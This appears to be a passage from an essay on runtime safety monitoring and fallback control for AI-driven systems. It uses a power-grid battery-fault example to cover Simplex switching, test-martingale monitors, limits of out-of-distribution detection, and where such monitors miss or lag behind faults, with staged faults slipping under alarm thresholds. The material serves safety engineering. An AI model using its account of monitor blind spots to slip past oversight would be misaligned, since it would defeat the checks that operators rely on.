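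Simplex protects against an untrustworthy controller, but not automatically against an untrustworthy model. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers have to design the switching rule for each use and usually need a model to predict where a command will lead. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) tested the approach on a simulated microgrid, a small local power network. The system switched to the backup only shortly before a safety violation became unavoidable. Switching this late is efficient if the model is right but leaves little time if it is wrong. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaced the advance proof that the backup is safe with checks during operation, which allows engineers to use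 backups that are hard to verify.

On the battery day, a switching rule based on the developers' model would have let the controller shut down the gas plant at noon, because the model predicted no danger. The monitor therefore also has to test whether the model still fits.

### Betting against the model

Suppose the grid model also predicts demand one minute ahead. According to the model, the prediction will be wrong by more than 10 megawatts in one minute out of 100, independently of earlier errors. Now imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and suspects that the true figure is 5%. Each minute with a large error multiplies the gambler's money by 5, which is 5% divided by 1%. Every other minute multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. The gambler gains most from observations that the model makes unlikely. If the model is right, the average factor is

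0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 1

so the bets are fair. By Ville's inequality, which also gave the earlier result about share prices, the gambler then has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching £1,000. If the monitor raises the alarm at £1,000, that is also the highest possible chance of a false alarm.

Statisticians call the gambler's running total a test martingale. It can grow very quickly when a model fails badly. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (2024) used one to monitor an image classifier, with a threshold of 100 for a 1% chance of a false alarm. On corrupted images, the total reached 10²⁰⁰.

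Suppose the battery manufacturer sends out the faulty update in batches of 2,500, ten minutes apart, instead of to all 40,000 batteries at once. Each batch adds 12.5 megawatts and causes one large error. The gambler's money shrinks by about 31% over the nine ordinary minutes between batches, but it still grows by a factor of about 3.4 from one batch to the next. It passes £1,000 at the sixth batch, 50 minutes after the first. If the grid can absorb 90 megawatts of unexpected load, the eighth batch would cause a blackout, which leaves 20 minutes to start the gas plant.

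This assumes that the gambler still had £1 when the first batch went out. A day of ordinary minutes would usually leave the gambler with almost nothing, because the bets are fair only on average and most of that average comes from rare lucky streaks. One remedy is to bring in a new gambler with £1 every hour. But each new gambler has a chance of up to 1 in 1,000 of raising a false alarm, so there could be almost nine false alarms a year. Raising the threshold to £1 million would cut this to less than one a century, but the alarm would then come at the eleventh batch, after the lights had gone out.

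*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) keeps the total chance of a false alarm fixed forever by dividing the £1 among all the gamblers in ever smaller shares. But with the paper's example shares and a new gambler every hour, one who started after a year would have less than a hundred-millionth of a pound, too little for all 16 batches together to raise the alarm.

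### How quickly monitors detect a broken certificate

Giacobbe and colleagues bet against safety certificates that assign a number to each state of a system, with a proof that this number falls by a required amount on average in the world model. In one example, a robot moves 0.01 units towards a target with probability 3/4 and otherwise slips back by the same distance. The number is the robot's distance from the target, which falls by 0.005 units per step on average.

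Suppose the real ground has a slope that the model leaves out, and the robot slips more often there. A single slip doesn't prove that the robot is on a slope, so the monitor scores each slip as +3/4 and each forward step as −1/4, then bets that the scores will be positive. The average score is zero on flat ground and positive on the slope.

The researchers tested several monitors in simulation, each with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. For a heating system, the best monitor gave more weight to evidence from similar states. It detected a 12% loss of heating in all 50 runs, after a median of 732 observations, but took 3,043 observations to detect an 8% loss. When the researchers weakened a different controller by 5%, its certificate failed at every step, yet each monitor raised the alarm in at most 19 of 50 runs. When they weakened it by 20%, every monitor raised the alarm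 in every run.

Small violations are slow to detect because they look like chance variation. In the paper's general bound, the number of observations needed to guarantee an alarm grows with the inverse square of the violation's size, so a violation half as large can take four times as many observations to detect.

The limit on false alarms also assumes that the model is exactly right, which no real model is. Large errors in predicted demand might occur in 3% of minutes instead of 1% without doing any harm, but a gambler would still typically reach £1,000 in about 14 hours. If they occur in 2% of minutes, the gambler loses money in the long run and will probably never raise the alarm, even if the extra errors come from a dangerous fault. Engineers can instead bet directly on whether losses exceed a tolerated level, as in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025).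 This helps when losses are small and frequent, but it doesn't help if the first loss is a blackout.

### The bound with a monitor and a backup

Let *ε* be the certified risk of the whole arrangement while the model holds, including times when a false alarm puts the backup in charge. As before, *u* is the probability that something outside the model happens. If it does, let *l* be the probability that the alarm comes too late or never, and *f* the probability that the backup fails after a timely alarm. The total risk is then at most

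*ε* + *u* · (*l* + (1 − *l*) · *f*)

Suppose *ε* is one in a million, *u* is one in a thousand, *l* is 20% and *f* is 5%. The total blackout risk is about 241 in a million per day, compared with about 1,001 in a million if every outside event causes a blackout. A perfect backup would lower the risk only to 201 in a million, because late alarms cause most of the remaining risk.

| Quantity | Where the evidence comes from | What it assumes |
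|---|---|---|
| *ε* | The proof | The world model is right |
| *u* | The operating log, records of similar systems | The future resembles the past |
| *l* | Drills with deliberate faults | The drills resemble the faults that will happen |
| *f* | Drills, the backup's own history | The same, and the backup doesn't share the fault |

If *u* is one in a thousand and the regulator's limit is one in a million, the expression in brackets must be at most one in a thousand, even with a perfect proof. By the rule of three, the developers would need about 3,000 drills without a failure to show this with 95% confidence. Three thousand drills of line trips would reveal little about batteries, so the developers also need a model of which faults can happen. The best they can do is leave some kinds of fault out when designing the monitor and then test it on those.

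### Whether a monitor can learn to detect anything new

Machine-learning researchers study this problem as out-of-distribution detection. A detector learns from ordinary examples only and must flag examples from any other source. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proved that no algorithm can learn to do this well in every case. If new and ordinary examples can look the same, the data can't determine which is which. Even if they never overlap, a finite set of ordinary examples may fit many different boundaries between ordinary and new. The paper also gives conditions under which detection is learnable. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, concluded that we shouldn't expect a universal detector among those that rank examples by how unusual they are, either.

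Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, disproved a conjecture from the 2022 paper. They showed that detection may still not be learnable when ordinary and new examples don't overlap, even if the learner can collect as many ordinary examples as it needs. Detection does become learnable if a known minimum distance separates ordinary examples from new ones, or if the probabilities vary smoothly enough. On the grid, a demand of 630 megawatts is far enough from ordinary readings to meet the distance condition, but a day with the corroded joint can have the same readings as an ordinary day.

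A more basic problem with many practical detectors is that they rely on features the model learned for its original task, which may not distinguish new inputs from familiar ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a standard detector could use its features to flag dogs. The detector scored 0.537, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The classifier had never needed to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two were very similar. They also found that the features best at revealing one kind of new image made the detector worse at finding others. For the same reason, a grid monitor tuned to detect line faults might be worse at detecting battery faults.

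Updating the monitor can make it less sensitive. Some monitors rank each new reading against all earlier ones, and *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) explains that readings from after a change then join the comparison group and start to look typical. But a monitor that is never updated can raise too many false alarms. In Balachandran's tests in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), detectors calibrated once, before use, raised 1.94 times as many false alarms as intended because ordinary data had drifted.

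Balachandran also proved a limit on how many faulty readings any monitor can catch unless someone checks which readings are faulty. Suppose 5% of readings come from a fault and look exactly like the most extreme 10% of ordinary readings. Extreme readings then make up 14.5% of the total. A harmless change, such as more households buying batteries, could produce the same readings, and every alarm would then be false. A monitor that may flag at most 10% of harmless readings can therefore flag only 10 of those 14.5 percentage points, which limits it to catching 69% of the faulty readings. If it may flag only one harmless reading in a thousand, and the faulty readings look like the most extreme 0.1% of ordinary ones, the limit falls to about 2%. This is a worst case, and a fault with more distinctive readings is easier to catch.

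### Recent tests on robots and power grids

Some of the best recent measurements of failure detection come from robots. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a monitor that detects failures from patterns inside a real robot's neural network. On a stove task, it caught 8 of 11 failures, with one false alarm in eight successful attempts. On a task with two cups, it caught 8 of 14 failures, including all six at the second cup but none of the four at the first. Those four attempts ended before the robot reached any state that the monitor had learned.

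*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) compared monitors for robots controlled by neural networks, including on tasks the monitors had not trained on. Five standard out-of-distribution detectors had a balanced accuracy of about 55% to 70% on the new tasks, and did about as badly on familiar ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of a monitor's accuracy on failed attempts and its accuracy on successful ones, so guessing gives 50%. In separate tests on a real robot, one of the five detectors scored 68% and 63% on two sets of new tasks.

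Published scores can also exaggerate how early a monitor gives warning. Failed attempts often last longer than successful ones, so a monitor can score well just by tracking elapsed time. *EgoOddball* (2026) describes an earlier test in which a simple counter scored a perfect 1.000. When the testers considered only the early part of each attempt, the score of a monitor that tracked the robot's progress fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

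*EvEMTBench* (Oelhaf, Kordowich et al., 2026) used four power grids to test machine-learning systems that detect and locate electrical faults. Some failures appeared only when the researchers changed the conditions. Systems trained on one grid were much better at detecting faults on another than at locating them. This is mildly encouraging for switching to a fallback, because a monitor can trigger a backup without knowing where the fault is.

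Adding more monitors helps only partly. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, a system with one detector for erratic movements and another for robots that keep moving without making progress. The work acknowledges that these categories may not cover every failure, and that combining detectors can increase false alarms.

### When the alarm or the backup fails

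In the original battery fault, all 40,000 batteries start charging in the same second. By the time the gambler has turned £1 into £5, the city is dark. The developers could add a rule that raises the alarm at once for any jump above 100 megawatts, but the gas plant would still take minutes to start. Only something as fast as the fault, such as the relays that disconnect a few districts, could limit the damage. A fallback helps even less with some other harms. Once an attacker has copied a secret key, no backup controller can undo the theft, which may not have changed any reading.

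The backup also has an ontology. Sha requires engineers to verify that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the backup, that the backup acts in time, and that it works despite every fault "under a given fault model", which someone has to write. A backup that holds 250 megawatts in reserve can handle a jump of 200 megawatts, but not one of 400 after the number of batteries has doubled. If its reserve reaches the city through the line with the corroded joint, that line may carry only half its usual power when the city needs it.

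Even a successful switch causes problems if nobody knows when to switch back. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the backup controller in traditional Simplex stays in control permanently. Their design adds a way to return control to the main controller and retrain it after an unsafe command. But if a gap in the model caused the switch, returning control before anyone has found the gap restores the original danger.

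### Restricting where and how the system operates

Developers can also avoid using the main controller in situations where the model is weak. Dalrymple's preference for well-understood projects was a version of this, and it also excluded projects in which small initial differences largely determine the result. The grid developers could apply the idea day by day, switching to the backup whenever high demand coincides with a storm, which happens about one day in a thousand. The main controller would then never run under the one outcome without a proof. Doing without it on those days loses little, although the backup's own risk then has to be counted.

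A more cautious rule would use the main controller only on days with ordinary demand and no storm. That covers 89% of days, but if half the savings come from high-demand days, the company would lose more than half of the savings. Neither rule would have kept the main controller off the grid on the battery day, when demand was 350 megawatts, the weather was calm and the line held. A restriction that uses only the model's variables can't exclude a day that looks ordinary in those variables.

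Limiting what the controller may do is more useful here. The developers could forbid it from shutting down the gas plant unless 250 megawatts of other reserve is ready, whatever the model predicts. Like the earlier allowance for sudden jumps, this would have covered the battery fault.

The restriction also costs money every day, because the controller was saving fuel by shutting the plant down. How much of the benefit people will give up depends on what they compare the restricted system with. Dalrymple argued that countries might agree to use advanced AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees if such systems kept more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI and were ready within 15 years. A grid company, however, would compare the restricted controller with the one it already has. If holding the extra reserve costs more than the AI saves, the company has no reason to install the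 new controller.
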